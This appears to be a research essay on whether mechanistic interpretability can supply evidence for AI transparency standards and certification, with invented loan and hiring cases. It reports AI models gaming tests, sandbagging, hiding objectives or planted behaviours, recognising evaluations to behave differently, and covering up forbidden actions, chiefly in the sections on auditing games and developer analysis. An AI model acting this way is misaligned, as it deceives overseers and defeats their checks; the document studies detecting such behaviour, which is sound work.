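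AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports that in November 2024 it became the first major cloud provider with an accredited certificate, and that its first follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. The certificate covers four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. It concerns how AWS manages the service, though a customer might conclude that an auditor had approved the models.

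IEEE has a registry of products with the CertifAIEd mark, but its programme pages don't give a total. According to IEEE, Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

Audits that examine a model's internals are rarer still. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had worked with queries and limited documentation. Public examples of certifiers going beyond this are hard to find. The best-known exercise in which auditors examined internals was a 2025 experiment. Anthropic gave some teams a model's weights and asked them to find an objective that its researchers had hidden in the model.

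## Where the standards' wording admits mechanistic interpretability

None of the main texts on AI transparency or explainability appears to require a finding about a model's internal mechanisms. Most leave the choice of method open, so a provider could still submit such a finding. How much it would count depends on the wording of a few definitions and headings.

### No known standard names it

Neither the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" nor the names of its usual tools appear in the public text of TS 6254, ISO/IEC 12792 or the EN 18229 drafts. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information, such as an applicant's age, from a network's activations. A *circuit* is a group of components that together perform a task. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features that people can often label. No standard or draft is known to use any of these terms, though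 one may appear in text that only buyers can read, such as the clause on methods in TS 6254.

No standards committee appears to have publicly proposed adding them either. Some researchers have come closer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for reviewers to work together continually on guidelines that would let auditors check this kind of research. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, turned circuits into statements for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that companies could use the research to assess the risks of their most advanced models, but notes that governance efforts rarely specify how. That still seems true of standards almost two years later.

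### A claim about postcodes

Suppose Nadia's bank replaces its scorecard with a language model from Corran, an invented company. The model reads each full application, including the address and a covering letter, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". A charity notices that the bank refuses unusually many people from three poor postcodes. Corran replies that the model represents postcodes internally but this representation doesn't cause refusals.

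The evidence is an ablation. Corran's engineers trained a probe on the activations in one layer of the network, and the probe identified the applicant's postcode 94% of the time. This gave them the directions that carry the postcode. They then ran 10,000 past applications through the model twice, once normally and once after replacing the values along those directions with their averages. The model refused 4,000 applications in the first run and 3,990 in the second. Thirty-five refusals became approvals and 25 approvals became refusals, so the ablation changed 60 decisions, or 0.6%.

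The result shows only that removing this representation from this layer rarely changed the decision on these applications. The overall result could still hide the problem that the charity noticed. If 500 of the applications came from the three postcodes, and all 35 people who would now get a loan live there, the ablation changed the decision for 7% of those applicants. Under any standard, an assessor should ask for the results by postcode.

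She should also ask Corran to remove the model's representation of debts. If that also changed hardly any decisions, the method probably doesn't work. Removing random directions would show how many decisions change merely from disturbing the network.

The assessor could also run a paired test, changing only the postcode on each application. If many decisions change, Corran's ablation has missed something. But the test misses cases where the model infers where the applicant lives from a school or bus route mentioned in a covering letter. If the model stores that inference in the same directions, the ablation removes it too.

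Corran's claim is hard to prove because it is negative. No number of examples can show that the model never uses postcodes, although a few clear ones would show that it does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls it a largely unsolved problem to make credible claims that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, even when the model's weights are public.

An assessor could file the ablation as follows:

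| Text | Mechanistic evidence | Where the result could go | What it would show there | What else she would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Usable | Ablation, or global post hoc methods | A list of causes without the postcode may be complete | The causes that did drive refusals |
| IEEE 7001 | Usable | Evidence for safety certifiers | Corran tested its claim | Materials to repeat the test; a log of reasons for each decision |
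| ISO/IEC 12792 | Usable | Verification and validation processes | Corran disclosed the result | Access to the weights; any results Corran left out |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | No place among the events to log | At most, technical documentation | Nothing about logging | Logs that identify the model version |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Unclear from the public scope | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
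| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Probably usable | Technical documentation or training material | General background for loan officers | Help with interpreting individual refusals |

### TS 6254: a method, but not quite an explanation

ISO/IEC describe their list of approaches as "non-exhaustive", so a company can use a method that isn't on it. Corran's method may be on it anyway, since ISO/IEC (2025) include a short subclause on ablation under empirical analysis. But "ablation" has more than one meaning. In *BASED-XAI* (2022), it means ranking a model's input features by importance, altering them in that order and recording how the model's performance changes. For Corran, this would mean altering the application form, not the network. The subclause's heading alone doesn't show whether ISO/IEC mean altering inputs, altering the network or both.

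The result also fits under the heading for global post hoc methods, which covers about four pages. Corran analysed the model after training, and the finding concerns its decisions in general. One ISO/IEC example of a global explanation is a list of rules or features that determine the outputs. A list of internal representations and their effects would be similar.

Corran's negative claim, "It wasn't the postcode", fits the definitions less well. It identifies no cause, so it isn't a rationale, and it isn't enough to choose a decision, so it isn't a justification either. On a strict reading, the ablation result is evidence that an explanation which omits the postcode has left out nothing important, rather than an explanation itself. If removing the representation of debts changed 2,100 decisions, however, Corran would have identified a cause and could present it as a rationale.

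Another difficulty is that anything the model processes is a *factor* if it can affect a decision. Corran in effect claims that the postcode isn't a factor, but its ablation covered only 10,000 applications. The model might still penalise a postcode in a combination of circumstances that none of those applications contained.

ISO/IEC define behaviour as "any observable effect of a given decision process". Explainability concerns the reasons for behaviour, and a note allows for the decision process to lie "implicitly or explicitly" within the model, so someone can look inside the network to explain an observable effect. Corran's probe found that the model encodes postcodes, which doesn't explain any behaviour by itself. The ablation is more relevant because Corran measured its effect on decisions.

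Two passages favour internal evidence. One objective in clause 5 is to ensure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons". Checking that an explanation predicts the decisions can't establish this, as the letter about parking permits showed. In clause 6, ISO/IEC also recognise that developers benefit from explanations of a system's "inner workings". Corran's engineers are the obvious readers for an ablation study, but the public text doesn't reserve such evidence for them. An auditor could also ask for it, if Corran wrote it up in a way she could follow.

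Because TS 6254 is only guidance, the result can't earn Corran a certificate.

### IEEE 7001: reasons by any means

IEEE's working group left designers free to choose how to achieve transparency. Winfield and colleagues explain that its draft standard specifies only the kind of transparency each measure provides and how to determine whether it is present. Mechanistic methods are therefore acceptable wherever they provide the required kind of transparency.

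Mechanistic interpretability tools would be most useful at level 4 for accident investigators, which requires a system to log the reasons for its high-level decisions. Corran's ablation wouldn't meet this level because it doesn't show why Nadia was refused on a particular day. Corran would need a tool that recorded which internal features influenced each decision and by how much.

But Corran could also tell the model to write out its reasons, then save the text. That would be much cheaper, and an assessor who checked only that the log contained reasons might accept it, even though a model's stated reasons often omit what influenced its output. A company that is free to choose its method therefore has little incentive to choose the more reliable evidence.

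The definition of transparency offers some protection against selective reporting. It includes the word "honest", which Winfield and colleagues interpret as excluding false or deceptive information. If Corran had run the ablation on twelve layers and submitted only the most favourable result, an assessor could reject it as deceptive.

The existing ablation is more useful to safety certifiers, for whom transparency "exposes the system's decision making processes". An assessor could treat it as part of Corran's verification of the system. The higher levels may allow her to repeat the test, for which she would need the probe, the code, the 10,000 applications and, in practice, some access to the weights.

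### ISO/IEC 12792: a finding with no heading of its own

Clause 5 of CEN-CENELEC's European edition introduces the model-level part of the taxonomy as dealing with internal functioning "at the level of model components and algorithmic processes". Taken literally, this describes research on circuits well. But no heading in that part is specifically for discoveries about a trained model.

Corran could put its result under "Processing performed by the model", but the system-level heading "Verification and validation processes" seems better because the ablation tests a claim. Corran could use "Access to internal elements" to state whether an auditor may work with the weights, which she would need to repeat the ablation.

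Filing the result under any of these headings would prove only that Corran had disclosed it. Every item is optional, so Corran could leave out the breakdown by postcode, and a bank that wanted it would have to ask for it in the contract.

### The European drafts: what a loan officer needs

The clause in Part 3 on interpreting outputs is the drafts' strongest link to explanations. According to VDE, human oversight under the AI Act must ensure the "correct interpretation of outputs".

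Corran can use ordinary tests to tell a loan officer how often refusals are wrong. Knowing what Nadia's refusal was based on would also help the officer decide whether to override it. Mechanistic methods might eventually show this, but the tool would have to work on one application at a time, in plain language and quickly enough to be useful. The contents list from DIN (2026) includes a subclause on the time available for a reaction.

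The ablation does none of this. At most, it could add a sentence to the overseers' training material: "In tests on 10,000 applications, the postcode rarely affected the decision." That sentence could do harm, because a loan officer who read it might stop looking for discrimination by postcode. An assessor could check whether she had stopped looking with a test for automation bias.

The ablation result does not obviously belong in the logs that CEN describes in Part 1, because those logs record events in a model's operation and an ablation is a study of the model. The logs would only help an assessor check that the bank is using the version Corran tested. The scope of Part 2, from CEN-CENELEC, is too general to show whether the result would belong there.

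Parts 1 and 3 each have a subclause on technical documentation, which is probably the best place for mechanistic evidence in the European system. Mahale says the AI Act requires this documentation to describe how a high-risk system reaches its decisions, and calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source of such evidence". Corran could attach the ablation to its description. An assessor considering the charity's complaint would also need results from bias tests, which a separate European draft covers.

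### Whether open wording is enough

Method-neutral wording is an advantage in a field that changes quickly. It lets Corran use techniques that didn't exist when IEEE approved 7001 in 2021. If the working group had prescribed the explanation methods popular at the time, companies might still be using them just to comply.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* points out that many regulators also specify outcomes and leave the method open. Its most specific example is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which in 2023 rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refuses someone because of her spending has to identify the particular behaviour that led to the refusal, but it can choose how to do so. Corran's ablation wouldn't satisfy such a rule, because Nadia would learn only what was *not* the reason.

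However, a company has little reason to pay for evidence that no clause requires. ISO/IEC 12792 defines attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated that "specified requirements" are met. If no requirement concerns internal mechanisms, the ablation adds nothing to Corran's certificate, and the breakdown by postcode might embarrass the company. The US Food and Drug Administration's experience suggests that general wording has little effect by itself. The agency's principles for medical AI emphasise clear interpretation, but it acknowledges that the devices it has authorised often have limited explainability.

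For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly considers compliance more likely to depend on reconstructing the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting its written reasoning as an explanation. An ordinary log can supply those records. The paper regards a full mechanistic understanding of long tasks as far out of reach, but considers it feasible in the near term to study particular mechanisms, such as those that make a model follow harmful instructions.

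So far, practice has fit the more pessimistic view better. IEEE 7001 has allowed mechanistic evidence for five years, yet public examples of certifiers receiving any are hard to find. Standards bodies could change this without naming a method by requiring providers to show that the reasons they give for a decision actually caused it. Corran couldn't meet that requirement by saving the model's own account.

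Nobody can yet reliably prove that a model contains no mechanism for discriminating by postcode, so requiring such proof would be premature. A conditional clause seems more sensible for now, under which providers that chose to submit mechanistic evidence would have to meet fixed conditions.

### What a clause would have to specify

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes technical standards as setting out requirements, test methods and documentation that others can audit and reproduce. Mechanistic evidence can fall well short of this. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about the same model if they used the same tool with different but defensible settings. The model was GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and its task was to identify who receives something in a sentence, such as the person John gives a drink to.

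Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, taking every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations planned in advance, 7,561 produced a claim. When Mahale compared these claims in pairs, they differed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the most influential choice, the metric for evaluating a circuit, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Disagreement fell to 27.1% when Mahale held the circuit's size constant and left size out of the claim.

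A clause that prescribed only a metric would therefore not be enough, and a provider should avoid claiming more detail than it needs. Corran's claim about a single representation is simpler than a description of a whole circuit, so these percentages may not apply to it. The clause would still have to settle the same kinds of choice:

| What the clause should fix | Example for Corran |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Removing the postcode representation changes fewer than 1% of decisions in every postcode |
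| The model | Version number and digital fingerprint |
| The test cases | At least 500 of the bank's own recent applications from each postcode |
| The method | Layer, probe and replacement values, all chosen before the test |
| Other defensible settings | Results for several layers and probes, including unfavourable ones |
| Comparisons | The same test on debts and on random directions |
| A check on behaviour | Decisions before and after changing the postcode on the form |
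| Access | An independent assessor can repeat the test on the weights |
| Expiry | A new test after every change to the model |

The normative text could be short: "A provider that relies on evidence about internal mechanisms shall document the claim, the model version, the test cases and the method, and shall report the results of all tests performed." A second sentence could require independent repetition of the tests for decisions about loans or jobs.

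Standards bodies would probably have to let each sector set the threshold, because how much influence a postcode may have is a legal and ethical matter. They could still require enough cases to test the chosen threshold. With 500 applications from a postcode, an assessor could be 95% confident that the true rate of changed decisions was below 1% only if the ablation changed at most one. The ablation changed 35 decisions in the three postcodes that worried the charity.

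## Whether mechanistic findings are reliable enough to serve as evidence

Before Halden's assessor accepts a finding about how its hiring model works internally, she needs to know how often findings of that kind are wrong. A standard can require Halden to describe its method, but this doesn't ensure that the method works. Researchers have tested several methods on networks whose workings or planted behaviours they already knew, and some methods did much better than others.

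### Four methods and how each can go wrong

Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the model marks applicants like Marta down for a gap in their employment.

She could start with a *linear probe*, which tests whether the network contains the information. For each CV, a layer of the network produces a list of activations, x. The probe calculates w·x + b, and an engineer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is positive for CVs with a gap and negative for the others. If the probe classifies 95% of new CVs correctly, Halden can claim that the layer carries information about gaps. But the probe may have detected something that only accompanies gaps, such as a shorter CV. The claim can also be true but irrelevant, because a network may carry information that never affects its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore recommends using probes only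 to generate hypotheses about causes.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need anyone to choose the concept in advance. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each z is that feature's strength in the CV. Training pushes most of the z values to zero, so only a few features account for any one CV. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "caring for a relative". The label may be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a study in which people gave the same direction in a language model very different meanings, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The absence of a feature is also weak evidence, because the autoencoder may have missed it.

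An *attribution graph* traces how features influence one another on the way to a particular output. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's network with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so researchers add an error term to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this correction makes the two behave identically only on the input being traced. The graph is wrong if the path it shows exists only in the substitute.

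*Interventions* change the activations of the original model and measure what happens. A researcher can remove a feature (ablation) or add one (steering). Lindsey and colleagues swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because the prediction could easily have failed. But, as with Corran's ablation, the effect might come merely from disturbing the network. Ablation can also make a feature that normally matters seem unimportant, because networks can have backup components that take over when a researcher removes the usual one.

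Researchers can guard against some of these errors by deciding beforehand what would refute their claims. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes work by Hanna and Ameisen, who set two conditions for claiming that a model plans a rhyme. The model has to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation has to affect what it writes. Halden's assessor could similarly require evidence that the model represents the gap and that removing this representation changes Marta's score.

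### Looking for planted behaviour

The most direct evidence for these methods comes from *auditing games*, in which one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group looks for it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

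That result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give an error rate. The score also doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed. Marks and colleagues introduced another technique that doesn't analyse activations, in which an auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. Other evidence supports deeper access. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

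Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of experiment repeatable. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

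| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the openings of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes a wide variety of prompts and the agent reads the responses, without examining activations. These tools require more access than a normal chat window, which usually won't let a user write the start of the model's reply. A certifier might therefore gain more from asking for this sort of access than for the weights.

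The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped with one model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The agent identified that model's behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, but in 15 when it could write the openings of many replies.

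Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A better investigator might have done more with the same tools, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available in December 2026.

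Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a bias learned from millions of documents could be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps someone predict what a model will do, also warns that results vary with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

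### What developers use internal analysis for

Developers also study the internals of their own models, and publish some of their test results in *system cards*, documents about a model's capabilities and safety. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind highlights Anthropic's work on "evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests could pass them by behaving differently during testing, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Behavioural testers can try to make their tests more realistic. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also look for a representation of being tested, suppress it and run the test again.

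A more recent system card suggests that auditors may come to depend more on internal methods. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These chains of thought were already unreliable evidence, and they may now contain less of the reasoning. As a result, Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into monitoring activations directly.

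The team has also investigated incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision. This resembles the job of an accident investigator under IEEE 7001. It is easier than certification in one respect, because the investigator knows what went wrong and looks for the cause, while a certifier has to find faults that nobody has seen yet.

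A certifier should treat a developer's analysis of its own model as first-party evidence, because the developer chose what to look for, which methods to use and what to publish. An outside assessor would need to repeat at least the most important interventions before relying on their results.

### Answers for a quarter of prompts

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

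A quarter is the success rate, and the other three quarters of graphs were not necessarily wrong. A laboratory can use a test that often gives no result, provided it knows how often the results it does get are false. But Halden's assessor must not treat an uninformative graph as good news. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the tool may have missed the plan. Similarly, if a graph of Marta's score shows no influence from her employment gap, the gap may have had no influence, or the tool may have missed it.

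With the technique Lindsey and colleagues used for their follow-up interventions, some effects inside the network automatically agree with the graph, so they can't refute it. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output. An assessor should do the same, and ask Halden to show how interventions change applicants' scores as well as to provide diagrams of features.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

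If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should be useful for practical tasks that depend on those concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests from a Gemma model's activations. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which used tricks to get around the model's safety training, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with tricks that were not in the training data.

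Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's version of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

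The autoencoders were useful for finding mistakes in the data. Researchers used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect that instead of harm. They corrected the formatting before comparing the methods, so the linear probes also benefited from the discovery. Still, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and kept them mainly as a tool for exploring unexplained problems.

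*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) strengthened the case against relying on mechanistic findings as evidence. The researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look respectable. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. The features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones.

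This pattern is a particular problem for an assessor looking for discrimination. If only a few applicants in a thousand mention a certain sports club, an autoencoder may well miss the corresponding feature, even though the model could use it to reject every applicant who mentions the club. Assessors are also least likely to think of testing rare features by other means.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of the autoencoders random or close to their random starting values. The table compares the scores of these restricted autoencoders with those of normal ones. The best possible score is 1.

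| Test | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether the features look interpretable | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that good scores on these tests are too easy to get, but they don't prove that normal autoencoders find nothing real, because the restricted autoencoders could still learn something. In one version, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. If Halden submits a feature with a convincing label, the assessor should ask how a partly random autoencoder would have scored, and what happens to applicants' scores when Halden removes the feature.

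Even a very large autoencoder can lose much of the information a model uses to predict text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when researchers inserted one with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Many explanations for one network

A staircase lamp may have two switches and be on whenever exactly one of them is up. An electrician could describe the rule as "at least one switch is up, but not both" or as "the first is up and the second is down, or the other way round". Both descriptions are correct in every case, but they suggest different wiring.

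Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny neural network to follow this rule and looked for every explanation that met the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They found 85 parts of the network that could each reproduce the rule perfectly on its own. They could interpret each part as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for roughly 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for them in the network's activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

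Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the experiment with other networks. Fewer than 2% of these had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two units to five. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four rules.

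Two honest assessors could therefore give incompatible explanations of the same model that both meet a standard's criteria. These networks were very small, and large language models might be different. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

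Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that there is a well-defined measure of how well an explanation fits a model, and that mechanistic explanations are falsifiable. Both papers can be right, because an experiment can rule out many explanations and still leave thousands that fit equally well.

How much a disagreement between analyses matters depends on the claim. Suppose that in one analysis of Halden's model, a "career gap" feature lowers Marta's score directly, and in another it acts through a feature for "unreliable". If Halden reports that the model treats carers as unreliable, the assessor can't rely on that claim, because only the second analysis supports it. If Halden reports only that the gap lowered her score, both analyses support the claim and the assessor needn't choose between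 them.

### What an accredited laboratory would ask

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory validating a method for examining a model's internals would have to establish whether the results are repeatable, how often they are wrong, and which cases the method covers.

| Method | Repeatability | Errors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Should be good if laboratories share data and settings | Easy to measure on labelled examples | Inputs similar to the test examples |
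| Sparse autoencoder | Sensitive to settings and random starting values | Missed 57% to 93% of known features in the harder artificial test | Depends on the texts used in training |
| Attribution graph | Depends on how the analyst builds and simplifies the graph | Gave insight on about a quarter of prompts; that is not an error rate | One input at a time |
| Intervention | Should be good if laboratories make the same change to the same inputs | Needs comparison with other changes, including random ones | The inputs tested |

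Simple measurements are more repeatable than explanations of how a network works. Two laboratories that remove the same direction from the same layer should get nearly the same change in Marta's score. But they may well disagree if each chooses its own way to find and describe a circuit, as Mahale's comparison of defensible settings showed.

To measure an interpretability method's errors, researchers need networks whose correct explanation they already know. They can write a simple program and convert it into the weights of a network, so that the program is the correct explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this and related approaches, such as training a network to follow a chosen explanation. These networks are good for catching methods that don't work at all, but a method that passes may still fail on a language model with billions of parameters, whose internal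 workings nobody designed.

Benchmarks with planted behaviours are more realistic, but a success rate alone isn't enough for certification. All 56 of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. The agent also gets ten guesses with no penalty for nine wrong ones, whereas a real assessor who accused Halden of ten kinds of discrimination and was right about only one would soon lose her accreditation.

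False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 hiring systems have a hidden penalty, and an assessor's method detects 58% of them, or about three. If the method also wrongly flags 10% of the 95 sound systems, it produces between nine and ten false alarms, and only about a quarter of its positive findings are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about three quarters would be correct. An assessor therefore can't interpret a positive finding without knowing the false-alarm rate, however good the method is at detecting real faults.

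A finding may also apply to fewer cases than it seems to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that a circuit can describe a model's average performance on a task well but individual cases poorly. A circuit that explains how Halden's model usually scores managers might therefore fail to explain Marta's 58 points. Researchers have also tended to study tasks that are easy to define and analyse, so their methods may work less well on an ordinary CV than their results suggest.

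Mechanistic research could eventually supply error rates for the models themselves. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to use a model's mechanisms to calculate how often it will fail, including failures too rare to appear in any test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan as a pipeline with several parts still missing. If it worked, an assessor could make claims about errors much rarer than those 3,000 test applications can reveal. The plan is still at the research stage, and there is no method yet for a laboratory to validate.

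### Evidence for one claim at a time

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that it now focuses on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

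Anthropic's team changed course partly because it needs evidence from inside models now, for monitoring and for investigating incidents. Neither use depends on understanding everything a model does, so the change does not necessarily mean that the field has failed. It is certainly a reason, though, not to write a standard that requires a complete mechanistic explanation.

Much of certification doesn't depend on a complete understanding of the network. A doctor can use an X-ray to show that a bone is broken without knowing how the rest of the body works. Similarly, Halden's assessor can show that removing the representation of employment gaps raises carers' scores by nine points on average, even if she doesn't understand most of the network. Incomplete knowledge of the network would make her finding less general, but it wouldn't invalidate the measured effect.

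*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts a version of this argument. It says that evaluations based on internals are probably feasible already, because even a shallow description based on correlations can draw attention to something worrying. A method that couldn't tell whether a model was recognizing deception or intending to deceive would still be useful if it flagged both and somebody then investigated each case.

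Linear probes are most convincing as detectors, because an assessor can count a probe's mistakes on examples with known answers without assuming that the probe has found the model's own concept of harm. She has to keep checking it, since a probe that works on this year's applications may fail on next year's.

Interventions can support a claim that something affects a model's decisions, provided the effect is larger than that of random changes and also appears in an ordinary paired test. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are better for finding things to test, such as a sports club the assessor would never have thought of.

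Claims that something is absent are much weaker. An autoencoder that misses most rare features can't show that a model has no feature for a sports club. An ablation is somewhat better evidence because it measures an effect, but backup components or a badly chosen direction could hide the real effect. Explanations of individual decisions are also not yet reliable enough to use as evidence on their own. Marta shouldn't have to accept an attribution graph as the reason for her score unless changing the facts shown in it also changes the score.

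### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would be an auditing game in which some models have no hidden penalty. Researchers could train 120 versions of a hiring model and plant a penalty in 60 of them, using several training methods so that no tool does well just because it suits one method. The other 60 would go through similar training without a penalty. For each model, assessors would give one answer instead of ten guesses, either naming a specific penalty or reporting none.

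Half the assessors would have only black-box access, including the ability to write the start of the model's output. The rest would also have the weights. Both groups would need the same time and budget, since otherwise the second group might do better by working longer. If access to the weights didn't improve the results, standards bodies would have little reason to require it for this purpose. The case for requiring it in decisions about jobs or loans would be strong if the assessors with the weights found many more penalties without raising more false alarms.

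Sixty innocent models would be just enough for a rough estimate of a group's false-alarm rate. If the group accused none of them, researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 5%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 innocent models, again with no false accusations.

Another experiment would test whether laboratories agree. Ten of them would receive the same model, the same applications and the same claim, for example that employment gaps lower scores through a particular representation. Each would independently measure how removing that representation changes the scores. A certifier could rely on any of the laboratories if they all reported a rise of eight to ten points, but not if their results ranged from a fall of two points to a rise of fifteen, because the finding would then depend mainly on which laboratory the company had hired. Repeating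 the experiment with a fixed procedure would show whether better instructions solve the problem.

Neither experiment would show whether the methods find faults that nobody planted. To test that, developers could keep old versions of models that later turned out to have a serious fault. Assessors unaware of the fault would examine the old version alongside comparable models in which years of use had revealed no similar fault. Such cases would be harder to collect than planted ones, and an apparently sound model might have an undiscovered fault. But these cases are closest to what a certifier faces with a new product, and success on them would justify giving mechanistic findings more weight than they deserve now.
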